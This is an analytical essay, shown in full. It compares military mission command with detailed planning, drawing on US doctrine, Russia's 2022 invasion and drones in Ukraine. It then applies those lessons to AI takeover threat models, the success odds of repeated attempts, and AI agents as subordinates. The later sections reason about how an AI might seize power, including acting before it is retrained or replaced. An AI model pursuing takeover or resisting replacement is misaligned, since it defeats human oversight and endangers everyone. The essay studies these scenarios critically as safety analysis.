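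*How The Army Fights*, a 46-page guide that the Army released on 7 October 2026, also says little about whether commanders should use mission orders or detailed plans. General Christopher LaNeve, the Army's vice chief of staff, issued it to prepare the force for large wars after two decades of counterinsurgency. As Military Times describes it, American forces first disrupt the enemy's command and sensors and strike with long-range weapons, then attack on the ground, while protecting their own supplies throughout. Large units do most of this. The Vanguard USA's *How the Army Fights says homeland is no longer a sanctuary* adds that the guide gives ground combat to divisions and the units below them, and long-range strikes to divisions and the headquarters above. A division commander could carry out his part of this with either mission orders or a detailed plan.

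In its one point relevant to command, the guide describes the Army's communications as "overly reliant on vulnerable space-based links" and calls for more robust ground networks, including fibre-optic cable. These would make delegation less necessary, because headquarters would lose contact with its units less often.

### Complaints about practice

Officers have complained for decades that the American army does not practise what it prescribes. In the early 1990s Lieutenant Colonel James Dubik saw a need to explain that a commander's intent should not be a long description of how he expects the battle to unfold. Ricks (2017) still thought the advice worth repeating in *How to do that 'mission command' thing*. Dubik also wanted training to give officers a common approach to tactical problems, not a common solution, and he advised commanders to train on as few tasks as possible at a time.

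The problem he described had apparently not gone away. Vego, in *Bureaucratization Of US Military Decisionmaking Process*, complained that American statements of intent were too wordy and often resembled lists of tasks. He blamed a planning process that had grown more cluttered since the early 1990s. Staffs briefed the commander at almost every step, which would be unnecessary if he did the thinking himself, and they added so much risk management to each step that caution seemed to matter more than boldness. Such a process takes time, and subordinates will find it hard to guess the reasoning behind an order written by a committee.

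Students at the Army War College who studied mission command listed the bureaucracy of everyday garrison life among the obstacles to it. War Room, the college's online journal, also cites a 2019 article in which General Stephen Townsend and two other officers called this bureaucracy "often at odds" with the Army's doctrine. A captain who needs several signatures to book a firing range will find it strange when the same superiors expect bold decisions from him in combat.

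Vandergriff (2018), in *How the Germans Defined Auftragstaktik*, thinks the Americans copied the words of the German method but missed its culture. He argues that armies have to select officers strictly, hold them responsible and build independence into their training from the first day. In his view, an army that looks for a checklist or a metric has already misunderstood the idea. This is a fair criticism of the 2012 terminology. But he compares the Americans with a German army that hardly ever reproached a subordinate for showing initiative, and the real German army was much less consistent.

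Other armies have similar trouble. Jim Storr, who reviewed British command in the 2003 invasion of Iraq for the British Army, criticized its headquarters as too large and its orders as too long. A long order takes time to write and read, so a battalion that receives one late in the evening has little time to make its own plan. Length alone does not prove that subordinates lacked freedom, however.

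Plischke trained as an infantry officer in Germany and then attended staff courses in Norway, which gave him an unusual chance to compare the two armies. Norwegian officers told him that they had long ago adopted mission command from the Germans. He could not find some of its essential elements in their work, and he sometimes thought that their planning process was incompatible with it. He concluded that mission command had practical consequences in Germany but remained a general philosophy in Norway. He warned that his own career had shaped his judgement, and neither he nor his fellow students knew at the time that they were part of a study. He also reports that German soldiers constantly lament the death of mission command and protest whenever a superior goes into detail. Their complaints could mean either that mission command is in trouble or that they still expect it.

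All this testimony comes from people who wanted more mission command, so it is better evidence of what bothered them than of how common the problem was. Measuring the gap would require comparing what orders allowed with what subordinates did, unit by unit, as Sigg did for three German divisions.

### GPS, radios and radar, 1989–1993

Berntsen and colleagues examined how four technologies affected mission command in American battalions and smaller units between 1989 and 1993, the years of the Gulf War and the new FM 100-5. Satellite navigation let units find their way in a desert without landmarks. Thermal and night-vision sights let them fight day and night. New frequency-hopping radios kept units in constant contact but also led superiors to expect immediate answers. JSTARS, an aircraft with a powerful ground radar, showed senior commanders where the enemy was in nearly real time.

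The researchers selected doctrines, technologies and operations, scored each one −1, 0 or +1 for its effect on doctrine and again for its effect on practice, and added up the scores over time. Technologies in the hands of small units mostly supported mission command, whereas networks that served higher headquarters coincided with a loss of trust between levels of command. The researchers saw the 1993 manual's emphasis on intent and trust as consistent with an attempt to correct this.

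The pattern is plausible because it depends on who receives the information. A company with satellite navigation can take its own route across the desert and needs less help. A corps headquarters with a live radar picture can see things the company cannot and may stop believing its reports. However, the scoring is too coarse to test this explanation. Three modest improvements in navigation would count +3, while a collapse of trust that spoiled a whole campaign would count −1. The researchers also chose and scored the events themselves, using principles that the Army wrote down in 2019. Many things besides radar, including the end of the Cold War, may have led the Army to revise its manual in 1993.

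### Russia's plan for February 2022

The war in Ukraine has tested these ideas on a larger scale than any other war since 1945 between armies with modern surveillance. Russia's plan for the February 2022 invasion depended on Ukraine collapsing. Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, working with Ukrainian officers, reported later that year that Moscow had expected to win within about ten days and annex the country by August. In *Innovation and Adaptation*, Bolton and Nagl (2026) name Russia's misjudgment of Ukraine's strength as one of three main causes of the invasion, along with a belief that the West was weak and Vladimir Putin's long-held wish to possess eastern Ukraine. Russia had met hardly any resistance when it seized Crimea in 2014, and it planned for something similar in 2022.

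The Russians kept the plan so secret that many tactical units received their orders only hours before they crossed the border. Because of the secrecy, Ukraine misjudged where the main blow would fall, and Russia outnumbered the defenders north of Kyiv by about twelve to one. But the invading units had no time to study the ground or prepare alternatives. Many of their officers had not known that there would be a war, so they can hardly have understood its purpose well enough to improvise.

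On the first day of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Russian airborne troops flew by helicopter to Hostomel airport near Kyiv, where transport aircraft were to bring in reinforcements. Ukrainian troops counterattacked and shelled the runway, and the transports never landed. The columns coming by road jammed north of the city, and the Russians left the Kyiv region by early April.

Mission command would probably not have saved this plan. A Russian captain with full freedom of action would still have been stuck in traffic, short of fuel and facing an opponent his superiors had told him would not fight. He might have found a way around an ambush, but he could not have supplied the troops and time the plan lacked. The plan failed mostly because its model of the enemy was wrong, and it was kept secret from people who might have pointed this out.

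### Initiative and control in the Ukrainian army

Ukrainian commanders had some freedom to respond. After General Valerii Zaluzhnyi became commander-in-chief in 2021, he allowed troops at the front to return fire without asking senior headquarters. In the first weeks of the invasion, local commanders, police and volunteers blew up bridges and ambushed columns, often with little direction from above. Years of fighting in the Donbas had given many junior officers experience that most NATO lieutenants lacked.

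Bolton and Nagl, writing for the US Army War College in 2024, believe that each year of the war in Ukraine has confirmed the principles of mission command. At Bakhmut, they write, software tools helped Ukrainian units act on their own initiative, while centralized command held back Russian units that had similar tools. At Chasiv Yar, the Ukrainian defenders used drones and predictive software to find and destroy Russian artillery.

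Their other examples support the conclusion less well. Russia took Avdiivka in early 2024 by sending in far more men and accepting far heavier casualties, which suggests that a centralized army can win if it is willing to accept such losses. Ukraine's surprise attack into the Russian region of Kursk that August began well because its planners had synchronized drones, jamming, deception and armoured units. That early success seems to owe more to careful planning from above, followed by quick exploitation on the ground, than to initiative alone, and the Ukrainians could not hold the territory. Their failed counteroffensive of 2023 had many causes, including minefields, inexperienced brigades, weak air support and problems of command. The campaigns differ in too many ways to credit their results to a style of command.

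The Ukrainian army has also kept centralized habits. The Spectator Australia describes clashes between an older tradition of central control, often with micromanagement, and newer ideas of mission command, which reached a crisis in July 2026 when President Zelensky dismissed a reforming defence official. Some officers have protested in public. In May 2025 Oleksandr Shyrshyn, a battalion commander in the 47th Mechanized Brigade, asked to leave his post and accused his superiors of setting senseless tasks that got soldiers killed.

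The Ukrainian army's growth may be part of the explanation. It now has about a million people, many of them led by officers with a few months' training, and it has lost many of the lieutenants and captains who fought in 2022. The German army responded to similar losses in the First World War with more detailed orders. A Ukrainian general who gives more detailed orders may be judging his new subordinates correctly, even if the habit then spreads to brigades with competent officers.

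### Drones and the temptation to interfere

Drones weaken one of the oldest arguments for delegation, that the man on the spot sees more than his general. In Ukraine a brigade commander can watch live video of a single trench, sometimes from a better angle than the sergeant inside it, and radio instructions to him within seconds. In the earlier model of ageing reports, information this fresh would favour an order from above.

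McDermott (2026) calls the result an "illusion of control" in *Drones Have Changed the Battlefield*, an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. A symbol on a digital map shows where a company is, but it may not show that the company commander has not slept for two days, that two platoons have lost their best sergeants, or that the men do not trust the replacements who arrived yesterday. The commander at the screen has excellent information about his troops' positions and may not notice how little he knows about what they can still do.

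McDermott takes his main evidence from the First World War. Aleksandr Svechin, later a well-known Soviet theorist, commanded a Russian regiment in 1915. That August his superiors ordered him to stay forward and protect a neighbouring corps, but the order arrived hours after his regiment had begun withdrawing. Division headquarters reprimanded him. When Svechin confronted the division's commander, he learned that the commander approved of the withdrawal and that headquarters had written the reprimand mainly to protect itself in its dealings with the other formation. Faster communications would have delivered the order in time, but would not have removed headquarters' reason for protecting itself. During a confused night withdrawal later that month, Svechin left most of the work to his battalion commanders, who brought the regiment out in good order.

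Two episodes are weak evidence, especially when both come from the officer whose judgement they vindicate. McDermott does not measure how often commanders in Ukraine interfere through video, or whether the units they direct do worse. Interference must sometimes help. A battalion commander who sees Russian infantry coming round the back of a house should warn the squad inside, and an inexperienced squad may welcome instructions as well.

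*Drone Warfare And Officer Training*, an article on lessons from Ukraine for European armies, argues that drone warfare has also moved decisions to lower tactical levels. A company with its own drones can find a target and hit it without asking division for reconnaissance or artillery. Such a company is a small version of van Creveld's self-contained force. Whether drones encourage delegation or micromanagement seems to depend less on the aircraft than on who receives the video and who may order the strike. Bolton and Nagl therefore recommend that the US Army train junior leaders on the new technology and give them the battlefield picture at the lowest possible level.

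The same technology makes it harder for senior officers to check what the screen shows. Colonel Ethan Diven, who heads the US Army's staff college, told British officers in March 2026 that he used to prefer going forward to see the fighting and talk to the sergeant involved. DVIDS's *U.S. and U.K Army leaders discuss armored warfare* (2026) reports that he now thinks the risk is probably too great. Command posts also give off more signals than they used to, which helps the enemy find them. He wants simple, clear orders that remain usable through "continuous contact" with the enemy.

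Enemy jamming or a supplier's decision can cut the link. Russian units communicated less well and flew fewer drones after SpaceX restricted their illicit use of its satellite network, according to *Emerging Technologies And The Enduring Principles Of War In European Officer Education*. Losing the network hurts any modern army, but a battalion that has relied on a brigade commander directing it from a screen loses its instructions as well as its images. McDermott proposes that armies test for this in exercises by cutting communications, exhausting the troops and sending reports to headquarters that contradict the digital map.

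## Would an AI need a near-optimal plan to seize power?

Some people think an AI system could take control of the world only with a strategy so long and exact that no intelligence could make it work. Others think it could start with a rough plan and revise it, as human conquerors have done. Nobody has seen such an attempt, so both sides rely on arguments and analogies.

### Why intelligence might add little to strategy

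In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman accept that AI will surpass people at programming, hacking and parts of science. They doubt that it will gain as much at long-range strategy, such as running a company for a decade or conquering humanity. In particular, they question the idea of "three-dimensional chess", their term for strategies too elaborate for people to follow. A chess engine may sacrifice its queen because it has an answer to each possible reply, and the only full explanation of the move may be an enormous tree of possible games. The tree is reliable because the rules never change and both players see the whole board. In a war or a market, many people act at once, and one wrong guess early in the tree makes every later step that depends on it worthless.

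One argument compares strategy to weather forecasting. Elaborate models are much more accurate than simple ones for the next few days, but their advantage shrinks for later dates. If plans are like forecasts in this way, a brilliant planner and a competent one will do about equally well over ten years.

Barak and Edelman infer from the test scores of Swedish men entering the army that jobs with longer horizons demand less raw ability. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, heads of companies with at least 250 employees about 0.85, and mayors about 0.6. But chief executives' scores rose with the size of the company, from 0.4 in the smallest firms, which suggests that ability does help. Doctors may also have scored higher because medical schools select students by examination, which company boards mostly don't do when choosing executives. And differences of less than one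 standard deviation between groups of people are weak evidence about a machine far outside the human range.

Barak and Edelman's other main argument is that an AI attempting a takeover would face people who had their own AI systems to write code, find security holes and test plans. They imagine two companies, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, the other run entirely by AI. If most of the benefit of AI lies in the engineering, the second company has little advantage. A takeover would therefore require powerful AIs with long-term goals that were far more useful, in several key fields, than AIs that do short tasks people can check. Otherwise humans could get nearly the same power from the safer systems.

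The history of chess counts against this hope. Teams of humans and engines used to beat engines alone, but Barak and Edelman know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human partner no longer helped. Their argument depends on human partners remaining useful in strategy.

### What has changed since 2022

In 2022 Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding results, had seen "very limited success" outside games and other simple settings. They also gave a reason to expect the difficulty to last. Suppose a system is rewarded only at the end of a 50-step task, and each step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end. It finishes about one attempt in 200 (0.9⁵⁰), so it rarely has a success to learn from.

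The formula still holds, but a model that has already learned from vast amounts of text makes fewer mistakes at each step. If 1% of steps fail instead of 10%, the system finishes 61% of its attempts. Since OpenAI's o1 model of 2024, AI companies have routinely used reinforcement learning to improve language models at mathematics, programming and other work with many steps. METR, an organization that tests AI models, rates each model by the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts this length at three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025. A later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth.

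Barak and Edelman were also sceptical about manipulation, noting that greater intelligence can be of little help in taking a bone from a dog. In the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. But a donation is a single decision, and the study does not show that an AI could control somebody's behaviour for years.

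These changes weaken the essay's argument less than they might seem to. Nobody can rerun a ten-year industrial strategy, but an AI can restart a programming task thousands of times, and a computer can check the result. Barak and Edelman gave much the same reason for AlphaZero's success at chess. They also expected AI to excel at work that people can evaluate quickly, which still includes a five-hour programming task.

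Their reassurance about goals has weakened more. They argued that systems trained on short objectives, such as predicting the next word, would have little reason to develop long-term aims, but companies now also train models to complete much longer tasks. The claim that the world is unpredictable doesn't depend on how models are trained.

### How far ahead can anyone predict?

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, uses chaos theory to make that claim more precise. In a chaotic system, a small uncertainty grows exponentially until the forecast is useless. After about ten days, weather simulations do worse than a guess based on past years. Even unlimited intelligence would not remove this limit, because no instrument measures anything perfectly. Heninger and Johnson think some important human behaviour is probably unpredictable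 for the same reason, which would make people harder to manipulate. They do not conclude that intelligence is useless, since past records can still show roughly how often it rains in March even though nobody can forecast whether it will rain on a particular day next March.

An idealized pinball table shows how little better measurement helps. Three round bumpers, each with a radius *R* of 2 cm, stand a distance *L* of 5 cm apart, and a ball bounces among them without friction. If the ball strikes a bumper a small distance *e* from the expected point, it leaves at a slightly wrong angle, off by at least 2*e*/*R*. By the time it reaches the next bumper, the error has grown to at least

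(2*L*/*R*) × *e* = 5*e*.

After *n* bounces the error is at least 5*ⁿ* times its original size. Even if the player knows the ball's position to within the width of an atom, the uncertainty after twelve bounces is about 2.4 cm, more than the radius of a bumper.

Now suppose the player buys a camera that measures 1,000 times more precisely. The number of extra bounces she can predict is the *n* for which 5*ⁿ* = 1,000:

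*n* = log 1,000 / log 5 ≈ 4.3.

Another thousandfold improvement buys another 4.3 bounces. Heninger and Johnson call these logarithmic returns.

But this limit applies to a player who launches the ball and then only watches. Suppose instead that before every hit she can measure the ball's position to within 0.1 mm and push it sideways by up to 1 mm. An error of 0.1 mm at one bumper grows to 0.5 mm by the next, but she sees it and pushes the ball back to within 0.1 mm of its intended path. She can continue for a thousand bounces while predicting only one bounce at a time.

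Correction fails if her pushes are too weak. With a push of size *u*, an error *e* at one hit becomes 5*e* − *u* at the next, so the error shrinks only if *e* is less than *u*/4. With pushes of at most 0.3 mm, that limit is at most 0.075 mm, and her measurements are not good enough to keep the error below it. In the worst case, the error on successive hits is 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 3.2 and 15.7 mm, and then the ball misses the next bumper.

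Looking too rarely has the same effect. After three bounces without correction, an error of 0.1 mm has grown to 12.5 mm, too large for a 1 mm push to correct. Moltke had this problem on the Marne in 1914, when he didn't send an officer to see his armies until the fourth day of the battle. If the ball drops out of the bottom of the table, the player can no longer correct its path at all.

So an adaptive plan can work without long-range prediction as long as information arrives in time, the planner has the means to act on it, and the plan can survive any single error, though a human opponent will try to prevent all three.

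### Does the chaos argument prove too much?

People complete long projects despite chaos. American engineers landed men on the moon eight years after President Kennedy set the goal, though nobody in 1961 could have predicted the events of 1969. Unpredictability alone therefore does not defeat long-range strategy, and anyone who argues from chaos has to show that human strategists have already found nearly all the regularities worth finding. Barak and Edelman offer the Swedish test scores, which are weak evidence for this. Heninger and Johnson do not try to show it, and they say that many tasks leave ample room to improve on human performance.

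A strategist can also control or avoid what they cannot predict. Good pinball players try to keep the ball away from the bumpers. They catch it on a flipper, hold it still and shoot it up a ramp that returns it to the flipper. A rigid pendulum balanced upside down falls at the slightest disturbance, but it stays up without any forecasting if a motor shakes its pivot up and down fast enough. Fast reactions can also partly replace foresight, and software can react much faster than people.

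Unlike pendulums, people notice when somebody is trying to control them, and they can make themselves unpredictable on purpose. If guards roll dice to choose when to inspect, no amount of intelligence is enough to predict the schedule. So the replies show that chaos does not make a takeover impossible, but not how an intelligent opponent would fare.

A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay argued that they would have to rule out every strategy that humans could not match, because an AI would need only one. That is a fair demand of anyone who claims that AI cannot win. But someone who claims that it would win also has to show that such a strategy exists and that the AI could find it and carry it out.

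### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts about AI, drew on military history in a June 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, to object to a simple model of takeover. In that model, an AI starts in one laboratory with few resources, so it would need godlike powers to become stronger than the rest of the world combined.

Kokotajlo gave three counterexamples from the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés overthrew the Aztec Empire in Mexico, and Francisco Pizarro the Inca Empire in Peru. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean, from which Portugal tried to control the region's trade. None of them had invincible weapons. Their guns took two minutes to reload, and many Spaniards exchanged their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour because it was more comfortable and almost as good. He describes conquest as largely diplomatic,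 in that the conqueror starts small and each victory brings allies for the next battle. Kokotajlo says native allies made up 98% of Cortés's army.

Cortés did not follow an optimized plan. In 1520 he left the Aztec capital to fight a Spanish force that had come to arrest him, defeated it and recruited most of its men. A few weeks later the Aztecs killed many of his men and drove him out of the city. He recovered in Tlaxcala, a state allied with him, built boats for the lake around the capital, and besieged the city in 1521.

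Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan between Cortés's flight and his return. EBSCO's *Smallpox Kills Thousands of Indigenous Americans* says the disease contributed to the collapse of Aztec resistance. An epidemic may also have killed the Inca emperor whose death led to the civil war that Pizarro exploited. These epidemics limit what the two cases can show about a small force facing a healthy society. Disease does not explain Afonso's success, because his opponents had long lived with the same infections as the Portuguese. But he depended heavily on ships and cannon, and he took ports, not the large states behind them.

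Local allies raise a different problem for the comparison. Restall writes in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) that native and black fighters vastly outnumbered the conquistadors, and that native people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary role. On this view, a large coalition defeated the Aztecs and a small part of it ended up in charge. That supports Kokotajlo's point about diplomacy, but it also means that comparing a few hundred Spaniards with an empire of millions greatly exaggerates what the Spaniards achieved on their own. Tlaxcala, which allied with the Spaniards, had been at war with the Aztecs for generations. An AI that wanted human allies would need similar divisions it could use, among people who feared it less than they feared each other.

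Kokotajlo's selection of cases is the weakest part of his argument. He began with two famous successes, predicted that there would be others and found Afonso after some searching. When someone asked about failures, he estimated that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. Counting those, two of eight to fourteen expeditions conquered an empire, or roughly 14 to 25 per cent. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in 1520, led one of the failed expeditions. He set out in 1527 with about 600 people to explore and settle Florida, and only four of them reached Mexico City, nine years later.

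The low rate may count unfairly against the comparison, since Kokotajlo points out that the Americas had no other empires as large as the Aztec and Inca ones. If an expedition starved in a swamp, we learn little about how it would have fared against an empire. But counting only attacks on great empires leaves just two cases, and he adds that attempts to conquer India had probably failed before one succeeded.

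The conquerors also survived mistakes. Pizarro's first two voyages towards Peru achieved little, and he sailed back to Panama and tried again. Afonso captured Goa in 1510, lost it within months and then retook it. Their improvised plans were adequate partly because they could retreat to places where their opponents could not follow.

### Numbers and superior ability

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to lead the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, based his argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) on the number of AI systems that could be run. He supposed that AI systems had roughly human abilities and cooperated, for whatever reason, to overthrow humanity. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so on the estimates he used, whoever trained the first one could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each.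 That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

If Karnofsky is right, no copy would have to be a strategic genius. Like the attackers at the Suez Canal or in Belarus, the copies could win with a plan that would have ruined a smaller force. The exact number of copies is uncertain. Karnofsky assumed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036, and a model that reasons at length before it answers uses more computing power, so the same computers would run fewer copies. Even a much smaller number could still be enormous by the standards of any army.

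The assumption of cooperation matters more than the number. Barak and Edelman expect people to defend themselves with AI systems, while Karnofsky supposes that those systems might side with the attackers. If they didn't, the attackers would face large numbers of AIs as well as people. Karnofsky states this assumption openly but leaves the reasons for it to other essays, so his argument covers what would follow from such a coalition, not how likely one is. He concedes that people could make things harder for the AIs by switching off servers, but he doesn't find this very reassuring.

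Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, base their argument on superior ability instead. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they compare humanity to a person playing chess against Stockfish, one of the strongest engines. Anyone can predict that Stockfish will win, even without being able to predict its moves. They are similarly confident that humanity would lose to a superintelligence, an AI better than people at nearly every mental task, although they cannot say what its plan would be. The book includes a takeover story as an illustration, not a forecast of the details.

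Their chess comparison answers one common objection well. Even if human writers have failed to describe a convincing plan, that is poor evidence that a much better strategist could not find one. But Stockfish begins with the same pieces as its opponent, and an ordinary club player would beat it if it started with only a few pawns. Humanity would begin with the power stations, the armies and the buildings that house the AI's computers. The two sides disagree about how large a handicap superior ability can overcome, and the comparison can't resolve this because chess has fixed rules and no hidden information. The handicap could also shrink if, as Karnofsky expects, companies and governments hand over more and more work to AI for ordinary economic reasons.

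### Why an adequate plan might still fail

Whether an AI would need an optimal plan to seize power is a separate question from whether it would succeed. A chess grandmaster can beat a child without finding the best moves, and the child may still lose after finding the best moves available. The case of Cortés and the arguments about control bear mainly on the first question. Predicting success also requires knowing how good the available plans are, how strong the defenders are and what happens after a failure.

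Yudkowsky and Soares stress that humanity may get only one attempt at making a superintelligence safe. Engineers usually learn from failures, but if a safety method failed on the first system capable of taking over, nobody could try again. Tests on weaker systems help only if the method still works on a system that could take over.

An AI may face the same problem in reverse, and this is probably the best argument that an adequate plan would not be enough. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of success, a number invented for illustration. With ten independent attempts and no penalty for failure, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Now suppose that each failure has a probability *d* of alerting the defenders so thoroughly that they end the matter for good. If *p* is the chance of success on each attempt, the overall chance is

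*p* / (*p* + *d* − *pd*).

| Chance that a failure ends everything (*d*) | Overall success when *p* is 20% | *p* needed for 90% overall success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% | 82% |
| 90% | 22% | 89% |
| 100% | 20% | 90% |

A mediocre plan eventually succeeds if failures do little damage, but a plan has to be reliable from the start if one failure nearly always rules out another attempt. Far fewer plans meet that standard, though one that does may still be far from the fastest or the least resource-intensive available.

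Defenders can learn from an AI's attempt to seize power even if they don't end it. If every failure halves the AI's chance on the next try, an AI that starts at 20% succeeds only about 35% of the time, even with unlimited tries and no risk of being shut down. The Incas learned to trap Spanish columns in mountain passes, where horses were of little use, and destroyed several columns this way during their uprising of 1536.

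Secrecy and adaptation also conflict. Correcting a plan requires observing the results and acting again, and each new action risks detection. A plan that nobody may discuss or test is hard to improve. Russia kept its 2022 invasion plan so secret that its own units had no time to prepare alternatives. An AI working alone might avoid that problem, but it would still have to test its beliefs about people without those people noticing.

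Defenders may still fail to use a warning. The Aztecs had a very clear one in Cortés in 1520, but they failed to destroy his force while it was weak. The Incas could not retake Cuzco, and Spanish reinforcements arrived. Karnofsky expects some warning signs before an AI takeover but doubts that people could rely on them. He says that in civil wars and revolutions, people can quickly go from not fighting to fighting once they see a chance to act together.

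Barak and Edelman would rather make the first attempt less likely to work. They suggest using AI to help produce software with mathematical proofs that it is secure, and note that checking a proof is usually easier than finding one. If so, defenders could use work from systems cleverer than themselves without trusting those systems. This would help most against attacks through software and least against persuasion, which nobody can rule out with a proof.

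An AI with a poor chance of seizing power today could also wait for a better one. Waiting is attractive if people keep giving AI systems more control, but in the meantime the AI's developers may retrain or replace it, and defences may improve. An AI that expected to be replaced soon might prefer a 20% chance now to none later, and so make the attempt with a plan it knew would probably fail.

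## How would AI agents differ from soldiers in carrying out an intent?

Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of AI copies would threaten humanity only if they worked towards a common goal, and if their plan was adaptive, they would have to keep doing so after it changed. To achieve this, armies that use mission command rely on officers who are competent, trust one another and understand the purpose of their orders. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out with software tools and responds to the results. Two agents running on the same model would probably interpret an order more similarly than two captains would, but they may also misinterpret it in the same way.

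### Mission command with a machine as the subordinate

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) compares the principles of mission command with what machines can do. In its table, competence and risk acceptance apply to machines, but mutual trust does not. Shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative are rated "yes and no", because a machine can follow a simple order but may misinterpret the tasks implied by a broad mission. The ratings come from a 2020 work, so they predate today's language-model agents.

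Trust between a commander and an AI agent is not mutual, because the commander can gain confidence in the agent but the agent does not trust the commander in return. This may matter less than it would between soldiers, because an agent, unlike a lieutenant, has no career to protect when it uses its judgement. But developers can train a model to avoid criticism, and it might then avoid using its judgement, much as a timid lieutenant would.

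Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their idea with a fictional story in which an uncrewed vehicle has to carry an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander picks one of three routes, tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed, and asks for a report and a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7%, and the vehicle's message does not get through. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves once he hears of it. The detour would satisfy the German rule on departing from a mission, since the situation had changed and the vehicle could not contact the commander.

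The story is fictional, so the vehicle's correct judgment in it doesn't show that a real vehicle would judge correctly. A harder case would be a soldier whose condition worsened on the way. The order puts concealment above speed but doesn't specify how much of his chance of survival to give up for it, though a medic would probably know what the commander wanted.

Another example is a supply vehicle that always stays close to the platoon sergeant. Soldiers might think it had grown attached to him, when a quirk in its training makes it favour familiar data. Officers can often guess why a colleague did something because they would have had similar reasons, but the same approach may mislead them about a machine.

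### Long tasks and METR's warnings

METR estimates that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled human about 12 hours. The confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left too few failures to fix an upper bound, and a METR researcher called the measurement "extremely noisy". In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its estimates, and warned there that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

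A subordinate who succeeds half the time is not much use to a commander. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays METR's estimates that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, could complete tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes with 50% reliability, but only 25 minutes with 80%. Raising its success rate from 50% to 80% would therefore have required giving it tasks less than a fifth as long.

METR does not publish a horizon for 99% reliability. Measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects a similar trend at higher reliability, but with shorter horizons.

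Real orders also leave out much more than METR's tasks. Most of those tasks involve software, machine learning or computer security, and they come with full instructions and a result a computer can score. METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee who knows nothing about the project. Its agents did worse on messier tasks, and a mission order is deliberately messy because it relies on what the officer already knows.

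*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 20 November 2026) extended the measurements to longer and more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the main results, as reported by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at programming. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

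Naam, a harsher critic, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI companies' records of their own work show much slower progress. He finds that the length of task agents completed at 80% success inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than projections from METR's chart implied. Part of the difference could come from staff giving agents harder work as the models improve. Even so, the records cover real work, which lacks context that METR's tasks supply.

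Long tasks also require a worker to keep making progress after the easy gains have been made. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six AI models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Volunteers competing at the same task had already made 82 improvements. Each further 1% of speed took human contributors roughly $2,500 worth of labour, most of it spent on ideas that failed. With budgets of up to $10,000 a run, the best two models gained about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimated that people were better value than all the models at budgets above $3,300, and better value than some models at any budget.

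The trend is still towards agents that can revise a plan. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 2025 paper that introduced METR's measure, attributes the growth in the length of tasks agents can complete mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, both of which a commander would want in a subordinate who is out of contact.

### Copies that are right or wrong together

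Copies of one AI model think alike from the start, whereas the Prussian army used years of war games and staff rides to make its officers do so. If two copies have the same facts and the same order, each can make a good guess at what the other will do, even with the radios jammed. They can also send each other complete records of what they have seen, where a battalion commander would send a one-page report. But because they think alike, two copies that both need to cross a river may choose the same ford, unless something in their orders tells them apart.

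The more serious drawback is that copies of an AI agent can all make the same error. Suppose ten units each have a 90% chance of reading the commander's intent correctly. In the simplest case, human officers make mistakes independently, so all ten would almost never misread it at once. With perfect copies, there is a 10% chance that all ten misread it.

| The plan needs | Independent officers | Perfect copies |
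|---|---|---|
| all ten units to be right | 35% | 90% |
| any eight to be right | 93% | 90% |
| any five to be right | over 99.9% | 90% |

Copies of one AI agent therefore suit a plan whose parts depend closely on each other. They weaken a plan that relies on spare units, because whatever misled the first unit will probably mislead the reserve. At Königgrätz, Bonin waited for orders while Alvensleben marched without them. If every Prussian commander had been a copy of Bonin, no one would have supported the troops in the Swiepwald.

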